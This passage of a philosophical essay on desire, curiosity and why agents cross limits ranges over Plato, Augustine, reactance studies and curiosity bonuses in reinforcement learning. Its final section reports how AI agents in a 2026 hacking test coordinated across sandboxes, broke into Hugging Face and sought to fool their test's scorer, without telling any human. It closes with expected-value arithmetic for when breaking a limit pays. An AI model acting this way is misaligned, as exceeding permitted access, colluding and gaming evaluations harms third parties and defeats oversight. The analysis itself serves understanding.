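Researchers could learn more by studying children. If entering language creates a new kind of wanting, children learning to talk should increasingly want things because others want them, and be less satisfied when they get what they asked for. Finding this would give researchers a specific change to look for in machines, though it would not prove Lacan's explanation correct. Without such a change to look for, constitutive lack cannot help us decide whether a given machine desires.

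The view may still explain something about the people who use chatbots. *Verity and the Unbarred AI Other* (Seed, 2026) discusses a newspaper article about a woman who worries that her boyfriend "can't do anything" without consulting ChatGPT. A Lacanian would say that he has found an Other that always answers and seems to lack nothing, which spares him from facing his own desire. Black and Johanssen think it is healthier for a chatbot to be open about its limits. If they are right, people should come to rely more on a chatbot that never admits ignorance than on an equally accurate one that sometimes does. An experiment could test this without knowing what goes on inside the machine.

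## Plato's gods, curious programs and what a knower still lacks

According to premise 6 of the argument from lack, a system with ready access to its knowledge lacks nothing that crossing a limit could supply, so it would have no reason to cross one even if it had desires. The premise has some merit, because limits often protect knowledge, as a password does, or the ban on the tree in Eden, and a being that already knew everything would have no reason to cross such limits.

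### Why Plato's gods do not seek wisdom

In the *Symposium*, Socrates repeats what a priestess called Diotima once taught him about love. In Jowett's translation, in *Socrates' Speech from Plato, Symposium*, she says that no god seeks wisdom, "for he is wise already". Ignorant people do not seek it either, because they are satisfied with themselves and do not notice that anything is missing. The seekers are the people in between, who know that they are not wise.

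This adds a condition to the principle that we desire only what we lack. The ignorant man lacks wisdom, but he does not want it because he is unaware of the lack. Diotima requires a belief that one lacks something, since the Greek verb means "think". Jowett's version, in which the man has no desire for that "of which he feels no want", makes the passage sound like support for premise 1. But people can believe they lack something and be quite calm about it, as when someone realises that he doesn't know the capital of Mongolia.

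Her condition is too strong for desire in general, since a newborn baby wants milk without believing anything about what it lacks. The condition is more plausible for the desire to know, because it is hard to look for an answer without noticing that there is a question.

Premise 6 applies to a language model only if the model resembles Diotima's gods. It might instead resemble her ignorant man, who also seeks nothing, but only because he doesn't realize that he lacks anything.

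### How often language models guess

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measures something close to unnoticed ignorance. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced its test, which began with 6,000 factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. A model can answer correctly, partly or wrongly, or decline to answer. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version, defines the hallucination rate as

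wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions declined).

This figure excludes correct answers, so it measures how often a model guesses when it does not know. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis reported rates of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). Its October results were 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon (*Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026).

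Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly. Out of every 100 questions, it got about 5 wrong and declined or only partly answered the other 37. A model that knew as much but guessed as often as GPT-6.2 Astra would have given about 25 wrong answers.

Knowing a lot and noticing what one does not know are different abilities. Even the most accurate model on the test, Claude Fable 5.2, answers only 79% of the questions correctly, which leaves about a fifth of the answers it does not know. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model, has one of the lowest hallucination rates, at 8%, though it probably does not know more than models many times its size.

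The models that guess the most resemble Diotima's ignorant man, but guessing does not prove that a model is unaware it is guessing. A student may fill in every answer on a multiple-choice exam, knowing which ones she made up, because a blank never earns a mark. Training can reward language models for guessing in the same way. To find out whether a model is aware of its guessing, researchers would have to check whether its internal states distinguish guesses from knowledge, or whether it stakes less on its guesses when wrong answers are penalized.

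A model that declines to answer behaves as if it has noticed a gap in its knowledge. It joins Diotima's middle group only if it then looks for the answer, as some language agents do. *Curiosity Driven Knowledge Retrieval for Mobile Agents* (2026) describes an agent that operates phone apps and is, in this narrow respect, more like a philosopher than a god. When it is uncertain in an unfamiliar app, it looks up outside information and writes itself a summary, called an AppCard, to reduce its uncertainty next time.

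### Stored facts and undiscovered theorems

"Ready access to its knowledge" can mean several things, and only the most demanding of them would support premise 6. In the weakest sense, the system only needs to have the knowledge stored somewhere. Tom, one of the agents in Smallville, had a stored memory of hearing about Isabella's party, but the program failed to retrieve it when he needed it.

A system that can retrieve everything it has stored may still not have worked out what follows from it. The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed, shows how large this gap can be. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) mentions a proof of it that came from work with Anthropic's model Claude in November 2026. The proof is in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Such a proof starts from standard axioms that fit on a page, and Claude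 could have recited axioms like these long before. Nobody would have had to look for a proof if access to the axioms gave a system everything that follows from them.

Even a more powerful system could not derive every consequence of the axioms, because there are infinitely many and any physical system has limited time and memory. With more computing power it could derive more of them, and it might get that power by crossing a limit, for instance by running its search on machines it has no permission to use.

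A system that had drawn every consequence of what it knew would still not know everything. Reasoning from the axioms of mathematics will not reveal what is in a locked drawer. Knowledge also goes out of date, so a model that finished its training in spring has no information about what happened that autumn. A well-informed system can want to stay well informed, as Plato's strong man can want to stay strong.

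Premise 6 is therefore false of any system we could build. It is more likely to be true of an omniscient being, and a defender might say that AI systems will come closer to omniscience. If they did, they would have less reason to inquire. Whether inquiry needs a felt lack depends on what curiosity is.

### Loewenstein on curiosity as a felt gap

In *The Psychology of Curiosity* (1994), the economist George Loewenstein argued that curiosity is a feeling of deprivation that arises when people notice a gap between what they know and what they want to know. On this account, curiosity resembles hunger as Locke understood it. A woman on a bus who overhears half of a story about her neighbours is bothered by the missing half and may miss her stop to hear it.

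The theory explains why curiosity often increases with knowledge. Loewenstein and his colleagues showed people photographs of parts of someone's body, such as the hands or feet, and found that those who saw more parts were more curious to see the whole person. In another experiment, people practised using a mouse by clicking on blank squares on a screen. For some, each square hid a picture of a different animal, while for others the squares together formed a picture of one animal. Those with the single animal uncovered more squares, presumably because each click made them more aware of what they had not yet seen.

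Diotima would have agreed with Loewenstein that people who see no gap are not curious, but he adds that the gap is unpleasant. This is right about the woman on the bus, but less so about someone who spends a happy Sunday afternoon reading about octopuses with no question bothering him. The psychologist Jordan Litman later distinguished curiosity that feels like deprivation from curiosity that is a pleasant interest. The Sunday reader, like the diner who started on her lemon tart before she had time to miss it, shows that even people's curiosity does not always involve a felt lack.

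### Programs rewarded for surprise

Programmers have needed a substitute for curiosity because learning from reward works badly when rewards are rare. A program that gets a point only for reaching the end of a maze may wander about for days without reaching it, and until it does, it has nothing to learn from. The usual remedy is to add a bonus for exploring:

total reward = reward from the task + bonus.

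The simplest bonus depends on how many times the program has visited a state. If the bonus is 1/√n on the nth visit, the first visit earns 1, the fourth earns 0.5 and the hundredth earns 0.1. But in a video game almost every screen is slightly different, so nearly all would count as new.

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist, proposed in 1991 that programs should get a bonus for being wrong about what will happen. The program includes a network that predicts what it will observe next, and the bonus is the square of the prediction error. Suppose the network predicts that the next room will have a brightness of 0.2 and it turns out to be 0.9. The bonus is 0.7² = 0.49. A few visits later the network predicts 0.8, and the bonus has dropped to 0.1² = 0.01, so the program does better by going somewhere else. (The prediction errors in the section on AlphaGo were about reward, whereas these are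 about what the world is like.)

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, trained programs with curiosity as their only reward in 54 simulated environments, 48 of them Atari games. In 75% of the Atari games, one version got more points than a player making random moves, although it never learned from the score. In Breakout, where the player knocks bricks out of a wall with a ball, it learned to stay alive because dying brought back the complete wall, which it had seen many times. When both players in Pong were curious programs, their rallies became long enough to break the software running the game. But in a few games, such as Ice Hockey, novelty had little to do with points, and a curious program could do worse than a random one.

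### The noisy TV

A television showing static can trap a program like this, because nobody can predict the next pattern of dots. The prediction error never falls, so the bonus never runs out. Burda and colleagues tested this in a maze of nine rooms with a reward in the last one. Programs with no curiosity bonus never found the reward, while curious ones usually learned to reach it every time. When the researchers added a television and let the programs change the channel, learning slowed drastically, although some programs still found the reward eventually.

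*How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) recounts that Schmidhuber saw the problem in the same year he made his proposal. He suggested rewarding improvement in the predictions instead of the errors. A program would then earn nothing for watching static, because no program can get better at predicting static. This is a sensible definition of curiosity because it rewards a program for learning, but measuring improvement takes a lot of computation.

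Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, found a method that needs less computation. A network with fixed random weights turns each screen into a list of numbers, and a second network learns to predict those numbers. The bonus is the second network's error, which is small for screens like those it has often seen and large for unfamiliar ones. Since the second network does not have to predict what will happen next, chance events in the game should not matter.

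The six test games included Montezuma's Revenge, in which an explorer collects keys and treasure from rooms full of traps and rewards can be hundreds of moves apart. With the new bonus the program scored 8,152 points on average, compared with 2,497 without a bonus and 4,753 for an average human. A program with a bonus for failing to predict the next screen scored only 400. It kept going back and forth between two rooms. The game sometimes repeated the player's last move at random, so the program could never tell which room it would end up in, and this unpredictability kept earning it the bonus, as a noisy TV would.

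This was an important result in 2018, though other programs have since scored far higher. The method did not entirely remove the problem. *Beyond Surprise* (2023) describes a test in which such a program could watch a television from anywhere in a maze, and the television showed a new random image every time. The program earned its highest bonuses for watching television because the bonus measured novelty, and each image was new even though it was worthless.

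Once the program playing Montezuma's Revenge had collected all the points it could reliably get, it started jumping back and forth over a moving skull and walking between laser gates. Burda and colleagues suggest it did this because dangerous situations are hard to get into, so it had rarely experienced them. A forbidden room would attract the program for the same reason, so a bonus for novelty can pull a program towards the places its designers keep it away from. This would not be transgression, because the program does not represent the room as forbidden.

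The program has an information gap, in the form of a prediction error that draws it to new rooms, but we have no reason to think it feels the gap. Loewenstein's subjects also knew what they were curious about, whereas the program has only learned which moves tend to lead to a bonus. If researchers stopped its training, it would probably keep making the same moves through rooms that no longer held any surprises.

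### Curiosity bonuses in language models

Developers now train language models to reason by rewarding correct answers, and the models tend to settle into the same few ways of reasoning. Two recent methods adapt the older bonuses to prevent this. *Count Counts* (2025) estimates how often a model has reasoned in a similar way before, and gives a bonus for rare chains of reasoning. *CDE* (2025) gives a bonus for answers to which the model had assigned a low probability.

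An answer can also be surprising because it is wrong or makes no sense. A language model with an unlimited bonus for surprise could become its own noisy TV by producing endless gibberish. *CDE* therefore limits the bonus to a fraction of the ordinary reward. If a correct answer earns 1 and the limit is a half, an unusual correct answer earns at most 1.5, and an answer that earns no ordinary reward gets no bonus, however strange it is. As training goes on, the method also shifts the emphasis from exploring to getting answers right.

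These bonuses make a model's reasoning more varied, which is not the same as making the model investigate what it doesn't know. The title of *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026), a paper on why language agents should investigate, makes this distinction. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) also provides some evidence that language models choose different goals from people when they can decide what to learn.

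### Working out what a fact is worth

A system could also investigate things without a bonus for novelty, simply because the answers are useful. In *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that an AI can estimate the value of information, which is how much better its decisions are likely to turn out if it learns a given fact first. They are replying to people who hope that any very intelligent AI would share human feelings such as delight in discovery, and they call it a false dilemma to say that an AI must either feel that delight or never learn anything.

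Suppose there is a prize of 100 behind one of two doors, and you may open only one. If each door is equally likely to hide the prize, you can expect to win 50 on average. If you could look behind the doors first, you would be sure to win 100, so the look is worth 100 − 50 = 50. If you are already 95% sure that the prize is on the left, you can expect 95 without looking, and a look is worth only 5. If you are certain, it is worth nothing. In general,

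value of a look = 100 − 100 × p,

where p is the probability that the prize is behind the door you think more likely. A program can calculate this and look whenever the look costs less than it is worth. It needs a preference for winning the prize, but no pleasure in finding things out and no discomfort at not knowing.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI could learn to investigate things even when nobody could calculate the value of what it might find. In one of their examples, someone notices an odd patch of earth, digs it up out of curiosity and finds treasure. They say that human instincts about what is worth investigating come from past experience, mostly that of our ancestors. An AI could likewise notice that odd things sometimes turn out to matter, and adopt a policy of always investigating strange noises in the bathroom and of digging up discoloured ground when that is easy to do.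 They add that such an AI would have no reason to give itself a feeling of curiosity as well, just as people who open car doors to get into cars would not take a drug to make opening them delightful.

This argument shows convincingly that inquiry does not require the feeling, but it is less convincing as a prediction of how AIs will inquire. Estimating the value of every fact takes time and effort. A mind with limited resources can save both by relying on a general liking for new things, which may be why evolution gave us one. Yudkowsky and Soares think pure calculation is the most likely outcome for a superintelligence, but they grant that an AI that developers reward for exploring might develop its own drives related to curiosity. Bonuses like the one in *CDE* make this a realistic possibility.

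The calculation also has a weakness that the Montezuma's Revenge program did not. It values a look according to how confident the system is rather than how confident it should be. If a program is 95% sure of the left door but is right only half the time, it will value a look at 5 when the look is really worth 50. If it is completely and wrongly certain, it will value the look at nothing. Diotima's gods and her ignorant man therefore both see no point in looking, though only the gods are right. A language model that does not notice when it is guessing would have the same problem.

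### What a being that knew everything could still want

The door example also shows that premise 6 is partly right, because knowledge removes the motive to cross a limit in order to find something out. If a sign forbids looking behind the doors and breaking the rule carries a penalty of 10, a look at even odds is still worth taking, for a net gain of 40. At 95% confidence, looking would bring a net loss of 5, and someone who knew where the prize was would have no reason to look.

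But someone who knows where the prize is still wants it. Looking is worth nothing to them, but opening the right door is still worth 100. Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar point with a deliberately silly example of a superintelligence that wants to eat as much tasty cheesecake as possible. It might spend a million years and a whole galaxy's resources trying every plausible recipe. Once it had nothing left to learn about cheesecake, it would stop experimenting, but it would still have all the other galaxies to turn into the best cheesecake.

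Shortly before the passage about wisdom, Diotima tells Socrates that the gods are happy because they possess good and beautiful things. Plato's gods want nothing because they have everything worth having. Wisdom is only part of that, and having it does not guarantee having the rest. A computer that could play chess perfectly, for example, would know how to win from any winning position without necessarily having won a game.

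On Lauria's principle, we stop desiring something when we believe it is already so. A man who is sure at six o'clock that he will have dinner at seven can still want his dinner. Likewise, knowing its own future would not by itself leave an all-knowing being with nothing to want.

Knowing more can strengthen the motive to break a rule. Suppose looking is impossible and the rule forbids opening either door, with a penalty of 60. A program that has no idea where the prize is can expect 50 from opening a door, which is less than the penalty, so it leaves both shut. A program that knows where the prize is can expect 100, so it gains 40 by breaking the rule.

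## Augustine's pears and the motives for breaking a rule

The rule-breaker in the door example wants the prize behind the door. But people sometimes break a rule to get something they don't want, and their motive is then harder to identify. The best-known example is a theft that the Christian bishop Augustine described in *The Confessions*, nearly thirty years after he took part in it.

### The theft and three explanations of it

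In his sixteenth year, Augustine was at home in North Africa because his father was still raising the money to send him to study in Carthage. Late one night, he and some friends shook the fruit from a pear tree near his family's vineyard and carried off great loads of it. They ate a few pears and threw the rest to the pigs. The pears were not tempting, and he had plenty of better ones. He says he wanted to enjoy "the theft and sin itself".

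This answer worries him, because he thinks nobody commits a crime for nothing. When a man commits murder, we assume he wanted the victim's wife or estate, feared losing something, or wanted revenge. Even Catiline, a Roman conspirator with a reputation for pointless cruelty, had a reason. He committed crimes to keep in practice, so that he could seize Rome, become rich and powerful, and stop worrying about the law. Augustine concludes that Catiline loved something other than his crimes, and looks for a similar motive in his own case.

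Augustine's first explanation is that the boys enjoyed the theft more because it was forbidden. This is believable, but it does not explain why anyone would enjoy doing something forbidden.

Augustine then suggests that he was imitating God. In his view, every vice is a poor copy of something only God has, as curiosity copies God's knowledge and greed copies God's possession of everything. A boy who steals and gets away with it can feel for a moment as if no law applied to him, although Augustine compares him to a captive enjoying a false liberty. James O'Donnell's commentary on Book Two of the *Confessions* classes the ordinary motives for crime as "apparent" and those Augustine discusses from this point on as "genuine".

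The last explanation is company, since Augustine insists he would not have stolen the pears alone. But he keeps changing his mind about why. He says he loved being with his accomplices, then that their company was nothing, then that it produced his pleasure in the crime. They laughed at the thought of fooling people who would have disapproved. He adds that when friends say "Let us go, let us do it", people are ashamed not to be shameless. He also admits that at that age he invented misdeeds so his friends would not look down on him.

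The last two explanations seem to conflict, because a boy who wants to prove that nobody rules him should not care so much what his friends think. But he may have wanted freedom from God and his elders but not from his friends, as many teenagers do. Augustine does not try to reconcile the explanations, and ends by asking who can untangle the knot.

None of the explanations Augustine gives for stealing the pears includes a lack that he felt at the time. The boys had been playing games until late, and he remembers laughter. This counts against boredom, which someone who thinks every desire is a felt lack could offer as the motive. Augustine does think that a soul that turns away from God looks elsewhere for what it can find only in God. The young Augustine need not have noticed this lack. It resembles the one Lacan describes, except that Augustine believes God can fill it.

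### Whether a prohibition creates the desire to break it

In Genesis 3:6, Eve sees that the forbidden fruit is good to eat, beautiful and able to make her wise. She wants it for these qualities, and would presumably have eaten it just as happily with permission. She could get the other two qualities from other trees, but not wisdom. The verse does not suggest that she was hungry, or unhappy without the fruit.

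In chapter 7 of his letter to the Romans, Paul says he would not have known what coveting was if the law had not told him not to covet. He adds that sin used the commandment to produce all kinds of coveting in him, so he seems to think that the prohibition gave him new desires rather than just a name for something he already did.

The Danish philosopher Søren Kierkegaard, in *Begrebet Angest* (*The Concept of Anxiety*, 1844), denies that the prohibition awakened Adam's desire. Adam could not have understood the command, because he did not know the difference between good and evil until he had eaten the fruit. The desire would also have been a desire to use his freedom, so he would already have had to know that he was free. Kierkegaard thinks the prohibition instead awakened the possibility of freedom. Adam sensed that he could do something, but had no idea what.

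Kierkegaard calls this state anxiety. Unlike fear, it has no definite object, and it attracts people as well as repelling them. He sees a mild form of it in children's taste for adventures, monsters and mysteries. The threat of death only made Adam more anxious, since he did not know what dying was. Kierkegaard thinks psychology can describe Adam's state just before he ate the fruit but cannot explain the leap into guilt, and he does not claim that anxiety made Adam eat it.

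This is a good objection to reading Paul's experience back into Eden, but it does not apply to Paul or Augustine, who both understood what the law forbade. If Adam did not understand the command, he hardly saw it as a limit, so he was not yet transgressing in the sense that matters here. The fact that he feels drawn to act before he wants anything in particular would then not refute premise 5, that only a being with desires has a motive to cross a limit. His anxiety is also a poor example of a felt lack, because it is a feeling of being able to do something.

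### Reactance and the Miami detergent ban

A theory that the psychologist Jack Brehm proposed in 1966 supports Paul. Brehm argued that when people believe they are free to do something, and someone removes or threatens that freedom, they become motivated to restore it. He called this state reactance. Reactance should make the forbidden option more attractive and the permitted alternative less so.

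Mazis (1975), in *Antipollution Measures and Psychological Reactance Theory*, tested this on shoppers. On 1 January 1972, Dade County, Florida, which includes Miami, banned the sale, possession and use of detergents containing phosphates to reduce water pollution. About two months later, interviewers asked 76 women in Miami and 45 in Tampa, which had no ban, to rate the phosphate detergent they had used most in the previous six months. On an 11-point scale, the Miami women gave higher average ratings for all seven qualities, with an overall average of about 8.6 compared with 8.0 in Tampa. The difference was largest for cleaning in cold water (8.5 against 7.5) and smallest for gentleness (8.8 against 8.7).

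Mazis also compared two groups within Miami. The ban had forced 44 of the women to change brands, while 23 could buy a phosphate-free version of their usual brand. Both groups gave the banned phosphate detergents similarly high ratings. But the women who had changed brands, and so had lost more of their freedom, rated phosphate-free detergents lower, at an average of about 7.0 compared with 7.9 from the others.

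These numbers are weaker evidence for reactance than they appear. Nobody asked the women for ratings before the ban, so the two cities may have differed all along. The Miami women had also spent weeks using phosphate-free products, and Mazis acknowledges that if these cleaned less well, the old ones may have seemed better by comparison. Those who changed brands may simply have distrusted an unfamiliar one. *Counterfinality* (2018) offers another explanation, that people tend to think a means works better if it has a drawback. For example, they may trust a medicine more because it tastes foul. On this view, the ban was a drawback that made phosphates seem more powerful.

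People can also think highly of a detergent without having a motive to break the law. Some people in Miami did smuggle phosphate detergent in from nearby counties, but they may have been especially fond of it before the ban. *Reactance and Norm Appeal in Anti-Littering Messages* (Reich and Robertson, 1979) provides better evidence about behaviour. In three experiments with a total of 390 children at public swimming pools, messages that ordered them not to litter led to more littering than messages that appealed to social norms. This comparison does not show whether the orders increased littering or the appeals reduced it.

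*Legitimate vs. illegitimate restrictions* (2015) cites a meta-analysis of 20 studies which supported the view that reactance is a mixture of anger and negative thoughts. *Narcissistic Self-Regulation and Norm Framing in Everyday Playground Encounters* (2026) reports that recent meta-analyses also link a perceived threat to freedom with anger, negative thoughts and resistance. *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion* (2015), a review, lists reluctance to change and worry about deception, alongside threats to freedom, as reasons people resist persuasion.

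*Threat to Freedom and the Detrimental Effect of Avoidance Goal Frames* (2016) describes reactance as unpleasant and aimed at restoring a freedom, which makes it close to a felt lack. However, the person misses the freedom, not the detergent. Reactance also fits Augustine poorly. It requires people to believe that they were free to do the forbidden thing, but he thought that the law against theft was written in everyone's heart. He also does not say that the law made him angry.

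### Whether anyone wants a thing because it is bad

Augustine's search for a motive depends on the old view that whatever people want seems good to them in some way, which philosophers call the guise of the good. The philosopher Joseph Raz (2016) defends a version of this view about intentional action in *The Guise of the Bad*.

1. People who act intentionally do so because of some feature that they take to be a reason for the action.
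2. To take a feature as a reason is to think that it makes the action worth doing, at least in one respect.
3. Whatever makes an action worth doing in some respect makes it good in that respect.
4. So people who act intentionally believe that there is some good in what they do.

"Good" here is meant very broadly and includes being fun. The belief can be false, and other considerations can outweigh the good. Someone who breaks a diet may think he should not eat the cake, but he still thinks it is tasty. If a man says he did something because it was bad, Raz looks for a further reason, such as the man's enjoyment of hurting the victim or his wish to shock people.

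Raz's hardest case is a person he calls the Luciferian, who understands all this and wants to defy it by making an action's badness his reason for doing it. Raz thinks the Luciferian may really believe, irrationally, that badness is a reason, which would make him an exception to the thesis. Or he may be deceiving himself, acting from an urge to defy that his belief hides from him, in which case Raz thinks the thesis still holds.

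David Velleman (1992), in *The Guise of the Good*, thinks that philosophers who hold that we want only what we see as good have left out people who are "disaffected, refractory, silly, satanic, or punk". Nobody can believe "I am five inches taller than I really am", because believing something involves trying to get the truth right. If desiring something involved trying to get right what is good, it would be equally impossible to want something while thinking it bad. But people in a silly or self-destructive mood do want such things. Velleman proposes that desire aims only at what is attainable. This would explain Lauria's "death of desire" principle, and also why we can wish for what we think is impossible but cannot want it.

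Velleman's best-known example is Satan in Milton's *Paradise Lost*, who says "Evil be thou my Good". Anscombe had explained that Satan might despise goodness as slavish and value his "intact liberty in the unsubmissiveness of my will". Velleman objects that this makes him "a rather sappy Satan", who still pursues good things such as liberty and glory. Augustine's second explanation of the theft similarly gives the boy a mistaken love of freedom rather than a love of wrongdoing.

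Velleman also imagines smashing crockery in despair. He does it because it seems worthless, not to feel better, and he would avoid it if it seemed a good thing to do. Raz could reply that the smashing must still seem fitting to Velleman, since he says it makes sense in light of his despair, and that fittingness is a kind of good. But if "good" covers even this, it is hard to see what could count against the guise of the good.

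Velleman seems to be right about desire. A small child wants things long before it has any idea that something can be worth wanting. Raz himself accepts that some animals and some human beings act intentionally without making value judgments, so his thesis does not imply that a being must judge something good to have a motive for crossing a limit.

### Five motives for crossing a limit

If every desire is a felt lack, as in premise 1 of the argument from lack, then premise 5 means that only a being that feels a lack has a motive to cross a limit. Augustine's theft is a counterexample, if he remembers it correctly. If desire is just a disposition to bring something about, premise 5 is almost true by definition, but it no longer excludes AlphaGo or Isabella. A defender could instead claim that only beings capable of feeling have such motives. Human examples cannot test that claim, and neither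 could the hunger cases.

The motives in these examples, which can also occur together, differ in whether they involve a felt lack:

- Wanting the forbidden as such does not require one. Augustine remembers enjoying the theft, not missing anything beforehand.
- Wanting the thing behind the limit sometimes involves one. A starving man who steals bread feels the lack of it, but Eve could want the fruit simply because it looked good.
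- Wanting company may involve one, if a boy joins in because he is lonely. Augustine already had his friends, and was more afraid of looking timid in front of them.
- Wanting to assert one's freedom usually involves one when it takes the form of reactance, because the person is annoyed at losing a freedom. Someone who breaks a rule to enjoy feeling powerful need not have felt powerless first.
- Crossing a limit as a means to another end requires no felt lack of what lies behind it. A doctor who breaks into a locked pharmacy to get insulin for a patient has no wish to be in the pharmacy and does not need insulin herself. She only has to want the patient to live and see that the door is in the way.

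## AI agents that attacked Hugging Face during a safety test in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. They seem to have crossed this limit as a means to something else, like a doctor who breaks into a pharmacy for insulin. The agents wrote out their reasoning before they acted, so there is unusually detailed evidence about why they did it.

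### What the agents did

OpenAI used a test called ExploitGym to find out how well its models could hack. The test gives an agent software with a known flaw, which the agent has to use to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company left out some of the safeguards it applies for customers to measure what the models could do. Each agent ran in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, and OpenAI intended the agents to work without internet access or contact with each other.

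Many of the 898 tasks were impossible, and 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model. On 8 July an agent that had concluded its task was hopeless left a request for help in a storage system that the agents shared for installing software, and other agents found it and replied. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by researchers from two organisations that study AI risks, estimates that about 1,200 agents used this improvised message board and that 700 of them joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

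Between 10 and 13 July, the agents got into Hugging Face's systems using login details left exposed online and previously unknown security flaws. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company's finding that the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets, apparently connected with ExploitGym and a similar test. The agents also downloaded four of the company's private code repositories.

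Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI system had broken in, but the company did not yet know whose it was. OpenAI realized on 20 July that the system was its own and said so publicly the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on 27 June, but OpenAI staff on call decided the test did not need to stop.

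### Whether they knew it was a limit

These agents represented some actions as forbidden, unlike the curious program that kept jumping over a skull in Montezuma's Revenge, which was therefore not transgressing. The agents' instructions told them to use only the specified flaw, and one wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." METR found that agents often described their actions as unintended, and found none that concluded that hacking Hugging Face was part of the task.

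A few agents refused to take part, and one of them wrote that the others' hacking was "clearly unethical". Some limits also held among the agents that did take part. One asked the group for consent to email the owner of a private dataset and request access, but another vetoed the email because it would mean manipulating a real person. The agent that objected seems to have been the one that had found the stolen login details.

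But scruples like these rarely stopped agents from joining the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when it began, over 90% took part. METR found only a handful of agents that considered telling a human, and none that told one.

### What they were after

Most of the agents hoped to find out at Hugging Face how the test's scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Most already had a correct answer, because within hours of setting up the message board they had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But they had also read the research paper on ExploitGym, and concluded from it that the scorer would check how they got the flag and fail them for cheating. Hugging Face's conclusion that the agents were trying to steal the test's answers is therefore incomplete, as is OpenAI's first statement, quoted by Paubox, which described the models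 as "hyperfocused on finding a solution for ExploitGym".

METR had an AI model tag the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining during the busiest hour. An agent could have several.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
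| Exploring in case something turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Restarting the software they had to hack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The exact numbers are not very reliable, because METR did not have time to check them closely and relied for its analysis on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. The reasoning METR quotes does support the general picture, though what a model writes before acting may not fully explain why it acted.

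The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version of the test did not check how an agent had obtained the flag, so they could have passed days earlier by submitting it. By OpenAI's account, all their effort did not improve their scores. Their mistake makes their goal easier to see. If Isabella, the agent in Smallville, looks for Maria in the wrong place, we can understand why only if we know that she intends to invite Maria. Likewise, breaking into Hugging Face makes sense for an agent that is trying to pass the test and wrongly believes that a correct answer is not enough.

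The mistake also counts against premise 6 of the argument from lack, that a system with ready access to its knowledge has nothing to gain by crossing a limit. These agents had ready access to a great deal, including the answers, but they crossed the limit because they thought they were missing a fact about the scorer.

### Which human motive fits

The agents' behavior best fits one human motive for breaking rules, which is to break them as a means to something else. Nothing in the published reasoning resembles Augustine's enjoyment of the theft itself. Agents wrote things like "MAJOR BREAKTHROUGH!" when they found something useful, but a model that has learned from human writing can produce an exclamation without feeling excited. There is also no sign of reactance, the urge to win back a lost freedom. None of the quoted agents complains of losing any, and the agents took orders from each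 other quite readily.

Wanting to go along with the other agents is a more plausible motive. One agent recognised that it should not run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems and paused. Another then posted the word "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as authorisation to continue. A different agent admitted that the attack was outside the intended scope, then added, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Augustine similarly wrote that he would not have stolen the pears without his friends.

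METR found that once the attack was under way, agents new to the message board joined the attack very quickly. Agents often took up a job that others were already doing, without much thought about whether it would help with their own task.

The others' progress probably helped persuade agents that the attack would work, since the rush began soon after one agent found a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers. But this does not explain why agents gave so little thought to their own tasks. They may also have copied what others were doing, or taken it as a sign of what was normal. Augustine had a stronger motive, because he was afraid of looking timid in front of people he liked. We have no evidence that the agents cared what their teammates thought of them.

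But some of the agents on the message board did put the group ahead of themselves, so they were not simply trying to pass their own tasks. METR describes one that had promised to try an experiment that would almost certainly make it fail its task. It tried to put this off, and another agent pressed it to keep its word because the result would help hundreds of others. The first agent wrote that its "gut says don't throw away" the time it had left, but it decided to go ahead because the group stood to gain more than it would lose. METR could not confirm that it did. OpenAI had trained the research model to collaborate, and thinks that this training spread to situations where collaboration was not allowed.

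### The arithmetic of crossing a limit

Agents need no special taste for forbidden things to have a reason to cross a limit. Suppose a task is worth 100 to an agent. It succeeds 30% of the time if it stays inside the limit and 80% of the time if it goes outside. Crossing carries an expected penalty of 20, a figure that already allows for the chance of getting away with it. The two options score

inside: 0.3 × 100 = 30

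outside: 0.8 × 100 − 20 = 60.

An agent that chooses the higher score crosses the limit, because going outside adds 50 to its expected score from the task. It would stay inside only if the expected penalty were more than 50.

The incentive to cross is stronger when a task is impossible to solve inside. Staying inside then scores nothing, so with the same penalty of 20, crossing is worthwhile if the chance of success outside is above 20%. This fits OpenAI's finding that the 198 tasks no model had solved, which were 22% of the test, made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board.

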